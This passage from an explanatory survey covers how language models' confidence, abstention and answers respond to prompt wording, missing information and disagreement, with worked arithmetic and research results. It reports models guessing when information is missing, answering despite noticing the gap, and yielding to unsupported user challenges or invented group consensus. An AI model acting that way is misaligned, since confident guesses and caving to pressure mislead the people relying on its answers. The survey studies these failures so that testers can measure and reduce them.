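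*Look It Up* (2025) also found stated confidence fairly steady. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, confidence scores under two wordings of the request had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 questions. But the correlation would have been 1 even if one wording had raised every score by 20 points, which would have changed the calibration substantially. Testing for a change in calibration requires comparing the signed gap and the Brier score under each wording. *I-CALM* (2026) made such a comparison for GPT-4o mini and found that Brier scores and ECE hardly changed.

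The rating scale may also matter. Dai and Wang found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 used only 15 to 28 different values, and that the three most common made up 78% to 92% of replies. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.74 to 0.79 and GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, adjusted for difficulty so that 1 is ideal. *I-CALM* tried the same change on GPT-4o mini and found no clear benefit. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading out, so the same number implied a different level of confidence.

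Token probabilities can be much more sensitive to the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and calculated its probability after different prompts, using five small open models and four sets of questions. The average token confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout, which was higher than token probability's after the bare question but lower than token probability's after the original prompt. A cut-off such as "send anything below 60% to a person" is therefore valid only for the prompt the tester used to set it.

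### What to report

A calibration report should show the accuracy, the average confidence and the gap between them for each task, along with the Brier score, the baseline $a(1-a)$ to compare it with, and the AUROC. If it includes ECE, it should also give the number of bins and the noise floor. Listing how often the model stated each confidence value, and how often it was right at that value, will reveal a model that always gives the same number.

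Readers also need these details:

1. The exact request for confidence, the scale, and whether it came with the answer or afterwards. A second wording of the request shows how much the result depends on the first. For token probabilities, the report should include the whole prompt and explain how the tester combined the tokens.
2. The treatment of refusals and missing figures. ConfidenceBench's rule is to replace a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Across the benchmark, most refusals came on the word-recall questions, and most of those were about copyright, which has nothing to do with uncertainty.
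3. A check of the marking, especially for confident answers. If a model gives a correct answer at 99% and the scoring program rejects it, that answer adds 0.98 to the sum of squared errors, and a correctly marked one adds 0.0001.
4. A confidence interval for each score, and for the difference between any two models or methods. The tester should calculate it by resampling whole questions with all their runs, because three answers to the same question are not three independent tests.

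## Withholding needed information and adding disagreement

A model can have well-calibrated confidence on a fixed set of questions and still fail to adjust it when the evidence changes. A tester can check this by removing information the answer depends on or by adding a conflicting source. Unlike rewording the question or adding irrelevant text, these edits should change the answer or the confidence, so the tester has to work out beforehand how large the change should be.

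### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a model for the dose without mentioning the dog's weight. A reliable model would ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose.

The example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who collected more than 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets to test abstention. They define abstention broadly, so that a caveat, a request for clarification or a partial answer can count as well as "I don't know". The prompts cover six situations in which a model should abstain (every example below except the dose is invented):

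| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | What did Cleopatra eat on her tenth birthday? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won yesterday's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is Rome nicer than Paris? |
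| Underspecified context | A needed fact is missing | How much of the drug should the dog get? |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several readings | What is the capital of Georgia? |

The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model that always declines will not score well on every measure. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

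The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Among the 20 models tested, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama 3.1 abstaining about equally often at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

### Reasoning training and the reward for guessing

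Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, where reasoning made the models more accurate. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy but left abstention the same or lowered it. More reasoning had mixed effects for OpenAI's o1.

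Two pairs of open models are a small sample, and the researchers had checked the judge only on replies from models without reasoning training. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in open models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions abstained less reliably than the ordinary versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

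The reasoning models also did worse than 83 human participants. The comparison favours the participants because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a free-form reply.

The reasoning text often identifies the gap before the final answer ignores it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two steps separately. Leading open and closed models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Gu and colleagues then trained two open models on such questions:

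| | Abstained before training | Abstained after | Identified the gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

After training, Qwen3 identified the missing information but answered anyway on at least 14% of the questions. It failed to notice that information was missing on another 22%, so this was probably the larger problem by then. A tester who can read the reasoning should record both failures, because they need different fixes.

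Models guess partly because of how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores about 70, but also gives about 30 wrong answers.

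Subtracting points for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - k(1-p)$ points from answering and 0 from abstaining. It should therefore answer only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%, and the guesser's score drops from 70 to 40. With a penalty of 9 points, confidence must be above 90%.

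According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), nearly all successful training of reasoning models uses right-or-wrong rewards, which do not penalise guessing. This fits a result from AbstentionBench, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model Tülu 3 abstained less often after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They could compare stages because the developers had released a copy of the model after each one.

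In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. A tester can then ask the same questions with penalties of 0, 1 and 9 points and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

### Removing the right option from current models

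A high abstention rate can come from a general reluctance to answer, so the tester also needs to know how often the model abstains when it has everything it needs. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in eight recent models at high reasoning effort. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Each model answered each version three times.

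The table shows five of the models. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures:

| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Right when it answered, option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
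| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Removing the right option raised abstention by an average of only 5 points across all eight models. After a correction for testing eight models, the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right option is present. This is harsh on a model that abstains instead of guessing about an obscure finding it hasn't learned. Astra gave a wrong answer in about 3% of its responses to those questions, compared with 42% for Sol, but it also gave fewer right answers, 34% compared with 57%.

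The second version of the questions is more damaging, even for Astra. When the option Astra had chosen in 34% of responses was removed, its abstention rate rose by 11 points, so in most of those cases it apparently picked a wrong answer instead. It may have been choosing the most plausible option all along, without knowing the finding. Some of the "wrong" options may also be defensible, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no expert reviewed them.

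This experiment removed an answer, while the question itself stayed answerable. A test of missing premises can use the same paired design:

1. Write new problems. With a familiar one, the model may fill the gap from memory, as models seem to have done with the LeetCode exercises.
2. Delete one fact that the answer needs, and have a person confirm that no single answer follows from the rest.
3. As a control, delete a fact that the answer doesn't need. If a train travels for three hours at 80 km/h on a Tuesday, the distance depends on the speed but not on the day. Abstention should rise only when the speed is missing.
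4. Sort the replies into those that decline or ask for the fact, those that answer under a stated assumption, and those that invent the fact without saying so. "Multiply the dog's weight by 5 mg" is a good reply, but a judge that can say only "abstained" or "answered" might put it in either group.
5. Report the abstention rate with and without the fact, next to the difference between repeated runs.

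### How far confidence should fall

When the tester adds a second opinion, the rules of probability give the size of the right change. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two possible answers. An adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. If the model is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of disagreeing. If the model is wrong, that chance was 70%. The odds that the model is right start at 0.8 to 0.2, and the disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.7:

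$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{12}{7}$$

Odds of 12 to 7 equal a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model should have multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.3 and become about 90% confident.

In general, the model should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. On questions with two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so their advice should not change the model's answer or its confidence.

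This calculation, known as Bayesian updating, assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the first model's, but two models trained on the same text may make the same mistakes. Suppose the adviser is still right 70% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the first model is right and only 30% when the first model is wrong. Confidence should then fall only to 73%.

### An invented adviser

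*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow this rule. Most of its results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. At temperature 1, the model answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. The researchers took its confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy.

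A second prompt then repeated the question and presented advice from a fictional language model, described as trained on the same data and having an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx", which gave no information. Gemma's first answer was either visible or also replaced by "xx". With six levels of accuracy, this made $3 \times 2 \times 6 = 36$ versions of each question. Every version included a statement that Gemma could change its answer.

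An experimenter can hide a model's first answer from it by leaving that answer out of the prompt, because the model keeps no other record of it. This would not work with a person, who would remember what they had said.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Nearly 0% | 0% |
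| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12%, which follows from the other figures in its column, is the noise floor for this experiment. With its first answer hidden and no advice, Gemma could change its answer only because of random sampling or the slightly different prompt.

Gemma sensibly switched answers more often when the adviser was more accurate and when its own initial confidence was low, but it gave disagreement far too much weight. With its first answer hidden, Gemma was more likely than not to switch when a 50%-accurate adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. The threshold was 92% for a 60%-accurate adviser and 96% for a 70%-accurate one. The correct thresholds are 50%, 60% and 70%.

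On average, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the worked example, confidence would fall by about 43 points instead of 17, from 80% to 37%, reversing the answer. Agreement had almost the right effect, changing confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount. An average of such ratios can be misleading because the correct change is close to zero when a model is nearly certain, so even a small fall produces a huge ratio. The difference between actual and correct confidence is a safer measure. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points below the correct level.

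### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident. When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no information, its confidence ended up 21 points above the correct level, although it had learned nothing new. Disagreement pushes the other way, and the result for the user depends on which error is larger. Kumaran and colleagues found both in other models too:

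| Model | Changed after disagreement, hidden | Changed after disagreement, shown | Confidence minus correct level, hidden | Confidence minus correct level, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not available | Not available |

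The larger Gemma looks almost ideal when its first answer is visible, but only because two large errors cancel out. The errors don't cancel in GPT-4o, so it gave up its first answer about as readily whether or not that answer was visible. The "shown" columns are closer to an ordinary chat, where the model can see its earlier answers, while the "hidden" columns are closer to software that sends only the question and some new advice.

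A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not use the advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

Further experiments ruled out one explanation for Gemma's stubbornness, that it was copying the visible answer without reading the question again. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question.

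In another version, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. Seeing the answer then no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it, and Gemma changed it about a third of the time whether it was visible or hidden. This suggests that the effect depended on whose answer it was. But the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which alone could have weakened the effect.

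These models are all old now, and choosing between two latitudes is very different from most real conversations. But the method is easy to repeat on newer models, even when a service doesn't provide token probabilities.

### Pressure without evidence

A user can also challenge an answer without giving a reason. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) tested how models respond when a user suggests a price and then asks "Are you sure?" about the model's recommendation. Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

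In real life, "Are you sure?" may be weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because people tend to ask it when an answer looks wrong. A tester can remove that evidence by challenging every answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right, then reverses a random fifth of its answers when challenged. It loses 16 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, which leaves 68 right. Reporting only the 4 corrections would make the challenge look useful.

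Pressure can also come from a group. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) adapted this experiment for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about a plain-looking soup that was "surprisingly ______".

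Each model first filled the gap 100 times in its own words. The researchers then paired its most frequent word with one of the following:

- another word it had used in at least 5% of the runs
- a word it had never used, with a meaning near to, somewhat like or far from that of its favourite

In another 100 runs, the model chose among the two words and two unsuitable ones. Finally, it answered again after reading a made-up report that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the word of the original pair that it had picked less often without this information.

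| Word the others chose | Rise in the model's choice of it, with 10 participants |
|---|---|
| One the model also used | 49 points |
| Unused, near in meaning | 30 points |
| Unused, somewhat similar | 24 points |
| Unused, far in meaning | 0 points |

One participant moved the model by 22 points towards a word it also used. The effect increased with up to five participants and then levelled off. With ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model moved more than 2 points towards a word very different in meaning from its favourite.

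The researchers ran each question 100 times in each condition, so shifts this large can't be due to chance. They suggest that someone could steer a model through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few supporters, but they did not test this.

### Separating reasonable deference from yielding

Several words can fit these sentences, so moving towards other people's choice may be reasonable. If a model is 60% confident in one of two words and a participant who is right 70% of the time picks the other, the model's confidence should fall to 39%, and it should switch. Other people's choices are also direct evidence about which word sounds natural. In Asch's experiments, one line was visibly the correct answer, so going along with the group was much harder to defend.

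Rajasekaran and Vasileiou distinguish between informational influence, where others help to settle an uncertainty, and normative influence, where someone goes along with the group regardless. They consider the shifts towards unused words closer to normative influence. But a word that never appears in 100 runs could still have a probability of up to about 3%, and a model might choose it once it is on the list because it fits well. The models also showed no shift towards distant words, which counts against the idea that they would adopt any answer a group gives.

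The invented participants had no stated accuracy, so there is no correct shift to compare with the observed one. Some changes to the design would give the two explanations different predictions:

| Change to the test | If the model defers reasonably | If it yields to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The others are right 50% of the time on two-option questions | No shift | The shift remains |
| A random draw assigned the others' answers | No shift | The shift remains |
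| Nine of the ten copied the first | About the same shift as with one participant | About the same shift as with ten |
| The model is right in every run alone, and the others are only slightly better than chance | Almost no shift | A clear shift |

Kumaran and colleagues' 50% adviser is an example of the first control. Even when Gemma was 70% confident in its answer, it usually switched after this adviser disagreed, which reasonable deference can't explain. The six newer models would need the same test, preferably on questions with a known answer.

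Listing ten participants' answers puts the same word into the prompt ten times, and repetition alone might make the model more likely to choose it. To check for this, the tester can include the word ten times in a list that has nothing to do with anyone's answer. The tester should also include participants who agree with the model, because reasonable updating applies the same rule to agreement and disagreement. Gemma responded correctly to agreement but far too strongly to disagreement, so it was not just treating other people as well informed.

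## Finding the cause of sensitivity and reducing it

The tests so far measure how much an answer changes, but not what inside the model changes it. Finding the cause requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. If sensitivity rises and falls with some internal quantity, that quantity may be the cause. Changing the quantity directly while keeping the prompt the same gives better evidence.

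### Treating the model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the part of a model after a given layer as a mathematical function. Its input is the list of activations at that layer, and its output is the log probability of the correct answer. Suppose two wordings of a question produce the lists $h_0$ and $h_1$. If the lists are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the output:

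$$\Delta \log p \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each activation changes. This product is at most the length of $g$ times the distance between $h_0$ and $h_1$, so the length times the distance is an approximate upper bound on the change in the output.

Suppose there are only two activations and $g$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. A rewording that moves the activations by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5, changes the log probability by 2.5, the most the bound allows. A rewording that moves them by (0.4, −0.3), the same distance, changes it by 0. A large distance therefore allows a large change in the log probability but doesn't guarantee one.

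Liu and Chu measured these quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two wordings grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the bound grew too. In the image classifier they used for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object got closer together through most of the layers. But they had scaled the classifier's lists to length 1, which limits the distance between any two lists to 2. The language model's lists were not scaled this way, since they were about 70 apart, so part of the growth may come from larger numbers in later layers. A distance of 70 is also much larger than the small change that the approximation assumes.

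Within each family of models, those with a higher bound also switched between right and wrong answers more often when the template changed. This is only a correlation, and each family had just two or three models.

To test for a causal effect, Liu and Chu ran a model on one wording, replaced its activations at one layer with those from another wording, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probabilities under two wordings differed by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the activations three quarters of the way through the model's layers cut the difference to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference shrank in all 11 models.

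This confirms that the difference between wordings affects the answer through these activations, as expected, because everything the model computes from the prompt passes through its layers. It doesn't show that distance is what matters, because the replacement removes both the distance and the direction of the difference. Moving the activations the same distance in random directions would help separate the effect of distance from that of direction.

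Some of the gap may also come from how the templates end. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. A model is more likely to start its reply with a letter after "Answer:", so the letter's probability can change even if the model still chooses the same option.

### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1. Competition from words about computers can't explain this by itself, because higher scores for other words would lower Berlin's probability but not its score.

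They looked for the cause in the attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism. Some heads attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to "Berlin" when that text was present. The information these heads took from the irrelevant text favoured words related to it, but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Their contribution to "Berlin" fell mostly because the question itself contributed less.

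Part of this may be arithmetic, because a head's attention adds up to 1. If 30% goes to irrelevant text, 70% is left for everything else. Blocking the irrelevant text returns that share to the remaining tokens and multiplies their contributions by $1/0.7$, or about 1.4.

Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual prompts to pick about ten attention heads in each of four open models, then stopped those heads from reading the context. On four other tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. For example, if distractors had cut accuracy from 80% to 60%, it would rise back to about 71%. Blocking 20 heads, some of which also read useful context, recovered only 31%.

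The prompt stayed the same and only the heads changed, so this is evidence that these heads cause part of the loss in models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and no instruction training. It doesn't explain why irrelevant text also corrects some answers. In Zhang and colleagues' test with pseudo-words, such text corrected GPT-4.1's answers about as often as it spoiled them. Using the method as a remedy requires access to the model's internals and someone to mark which part of the prompt is context.

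### 132,000 prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for causes in the prompts instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, making 132,000 prompts with the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast scored each answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score across their 11 versions tended to have a smaller standard deviation, and a linear fit between the two accounted for 70% of the variation in average scores.

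Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it could be arithmetic. If all 11 answers score 90, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 20 instead, the average falls to 83.6 and the standard deviation rises to 20.1. Occasional failures will therefore lower the average and raise the standard deviation, whatever their cause.

The standard deviations also include more than the effect of wording. They include chance variation, because each version got only one answer. The judge also had to give different scores to answers that differed only slightly. Some variants added hedges such as "roughly", which can change the request, but the judge compared every answer with the original instruction.

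Instructions with high, stable scores contained more technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". This is another correlation, since such instructions may simply cover subjects the model handles well. Xie and colleagues then tested the idea by having a program add technical terms and directions to prompts for six tasks:

| Task | Average score before | After | Standard deviation before | After |
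|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

This is evidence that rewriting the prompts made the scores steadier, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the terms and how much from the directions. The rewriting also changed what some prompts asked for. One request for a Python function to sort a list became a request for one that used QuickSort. The answers vary less because the prompt is more specific. In medicine and creative writing, the answers became more uniform and somewhat worse.

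### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | A search on marked questions | The best template differs between questions |
| A vote over several wordings | One answer per wording | Keeps errors that the wordings share |
| More reasoning | Longer answers | Helps little with typos and stray spaces |
| Examples in the prompt | A longer prompt every time | May not help enough if the model is weak |
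| Training on varied prompts | One round of training | May not carry over to new tasks |

In *Brittlebench*, reasoning recovered only about 15% of the accuracy that Claude Opus 4.5 lost to small errors in the prompt. But even low-effort reasoning made GPT-5.4 much steadier when the prompt contained irrelevant text.

A fixed template is the cheapest remedy, but Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, shows why it can't do much for individual questions. Suppose one template gets question A right and question B wrong, and another does the reverse. Both score 50%, so neither is better overall, yet the choice of template decides the answer to both questions. Sadrieh compared two gaps:

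$$\text{interaction share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template overall}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst template on each question}}$$

In the example, the share is $1 - 0/1$, or 100%. Across 11 sets of questions and four open models, it averaged 54%, so more than half of the gap on individual questions can't be explained by some templates being better than others overall. The figure may be somewhat high, because one odd answer among as many as 15 templates can create a gap on a question.

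### Voting over several wordings

Suppose a model answers five wordings of a yes/no question, and each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three answers are:

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.84$$

The vote raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. But if each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the vote lowers accuracy to 32%.

Voting also helps less when different wordings produce the same errors. Suppose the model is always right on 40% of questions, always wrong on 20%, and right 75% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy on one wording is still 70%. The vote improves only the last group, from 75% to 90%, so overall accuracy rises to just 76%.

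*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses this loss as an effective number of votes. If $N$ attempts have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they count as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts can count as more than $1/0.3$, or 3.3. In the example above, $\rho$ is 0.64, so the five wordings count as 1.4 votes. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, did not fix this on competition mathematics.

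Voting often makes answers steadier without making them more accurate. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies for sensitivity to formatting. For GPT-4.1, a vote over several formats cut the gap between the best and worst results from 3.2 to 1.8 points, but accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 62.5%. DeepSeek V3 showed the same pattern. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini sorted questions into categories, and agreement rose from 0.71 with one wording to about 0.95 with a vote over ten wordings. However, the paper warns that voting can entrench a wrong answer.

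Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the weaker models also voted.

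### Calibration, examples and varied training

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested eight small open models on 52 tasks. Of the remedies that need little extra computation, batch calibration worked best. It averages a model's log probability for each answer over many questions and subtracts that average. If a format makes the model lean towards "yes", the subtraction removes the lean. Batch calibration significantly narrowed the gap between formats for six of the eight models and raised accuracy.

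However, batch calibration needs token probabilities and assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When the researchers made 90% of the correct answers the same, its performance fell more than that of any other method, because it corrected a justified preference as if it were a bias. Averaging probabilities over several formats reduced the gap in four models but lowered accuracy, since one bad format could distort the average. A single bad format has less effect on a majority vote.

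Training on varied formats gave the highest accuracy but reduced the gap in only one of the eight models. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) had more success with varied wordings in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct text. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.21 under the worst template when trained on a single template, and 0.36 when trained with one wording per batch. But several such methods lowered the worst-template score of Llama 3.1 8B, and under every method the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

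Putting four examples in the prompt worked about as well as training only for Qwen3-8B, which was already the strongest of the four models. The examples raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.66, compared with 0.67 for the best training method. Llama 3.2 1B reached only 0.19 with the examples, but 0.48 after training on a single template. Training is done once, while examples make every request longer, so the better choice also depends on how many requests the model will handle.

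Sadrieh proposes that training on several wordings at once achieves less than it could because their effects partly cancel out. At each step, each wording pushes every adjustable number in the model slightly up or down. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions for 57% of these numbers. This is less conflict than chance would produce, since random directions would conflict 75% of the time with just three wordings, but averaging still made the update about a fifth smaller.

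Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, ignores the smallest suggestions, finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the suggestions that agree with it. For suggestions of +3, +2 and −1, an ordinary average gives 1.3, while Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. In the two small models whose weights were all trained, Prompt-TIES and a close variant nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. Because the method changed only how the suggestions were combined, this result is better evidence than the 57% figure that conflict matters.

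### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A model that still changes its answers is safer to use if it gives low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to do this in three stages:

1. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how widely the meanings were spread, using a relative of semantic entropy.
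2. They used answers marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts this spread into a probability of error.
3. They gave the model a question and a finished answer, and rewarded it for stating a probability of error close to the one from the curve.

If the curve gives 30% and the model states 50%, the reward is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Any estimate within 5 points gets the maximum of 0.95. The answer is already fixed at this stage, so the model can't improve its reward by choosing easier answers. After training, it needs only one answer and one estimate per question.

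Jenane and colleagues compared this with a reward based on the Brier score, which uses only whether each answer was right. They trained on trivia and also tested on school mathematics:

| | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Reward based on spread | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

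Both rewards made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only the spread-based reward kept the model calibrated on mathematics. The ECE of 0.03 was very low, but the AUROC of 0.67 means the estimates were still only moderately useful for finding mistakes.

The target also shares a weakness with agreement between answers. If the model repeats an error in every sample, the spread is small and training teaches the model to state high confidence. The curve limits this overconfidence by assigning such answers the average error rate for that spread, but it doesn't identify which of them are wrong. The experiment covers one small model and doesn't test whether rewording changes the stated confidence.

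### Checking that a remedy worked

A lower flip rate can't show whether a remedy improved the answers, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a flip rate of zero.

Sadrieh's main measure leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every wording, to avoid rewarding consistent errors. But if training makes a model always fail a question it used to get right sometimes, that question drops out of the measure and the model looks more stable. Choosing the questions from the original model's results and keeping the same set after training would prevent this.

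A remedy can also keep a model from using information it needs. Before Kukreja and colleagues found the ten heads, they replaced the output of a much larger group of heads with the output those heads produce without context. This restored 41% to 90% of the score that the right answer had lost to irrelevant text, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit from text that stated the answer. A test with only irrelevant text would have shown the improvement without the lost benefit.

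To catch these failures, a tester can take the following steps:

1. Keep some questions and wordings out of the search or training, preferably including wordings by a different writer and at least one new kind of task. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a method that penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to different wordings. On familiar tasks, it made the two Llama models more consistent than any other method did, but the advantage disappeared on new ones.
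2. Compare remedies that cost the same. A vote over five wordings should compete with a vote over five runs of one wording, as well as with a single answer from a better model. If the repeated runs do just as well, the different wordings added nothing.
3. Count the answers that the remedy corrected separately from those it spoiled, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does for methods that replace a majority answer. If one remedy corrects 50 answers and spoils 10, and another corrects 140 and spoils 100, both gain 40 right answers, but the second spoils ten times as many.
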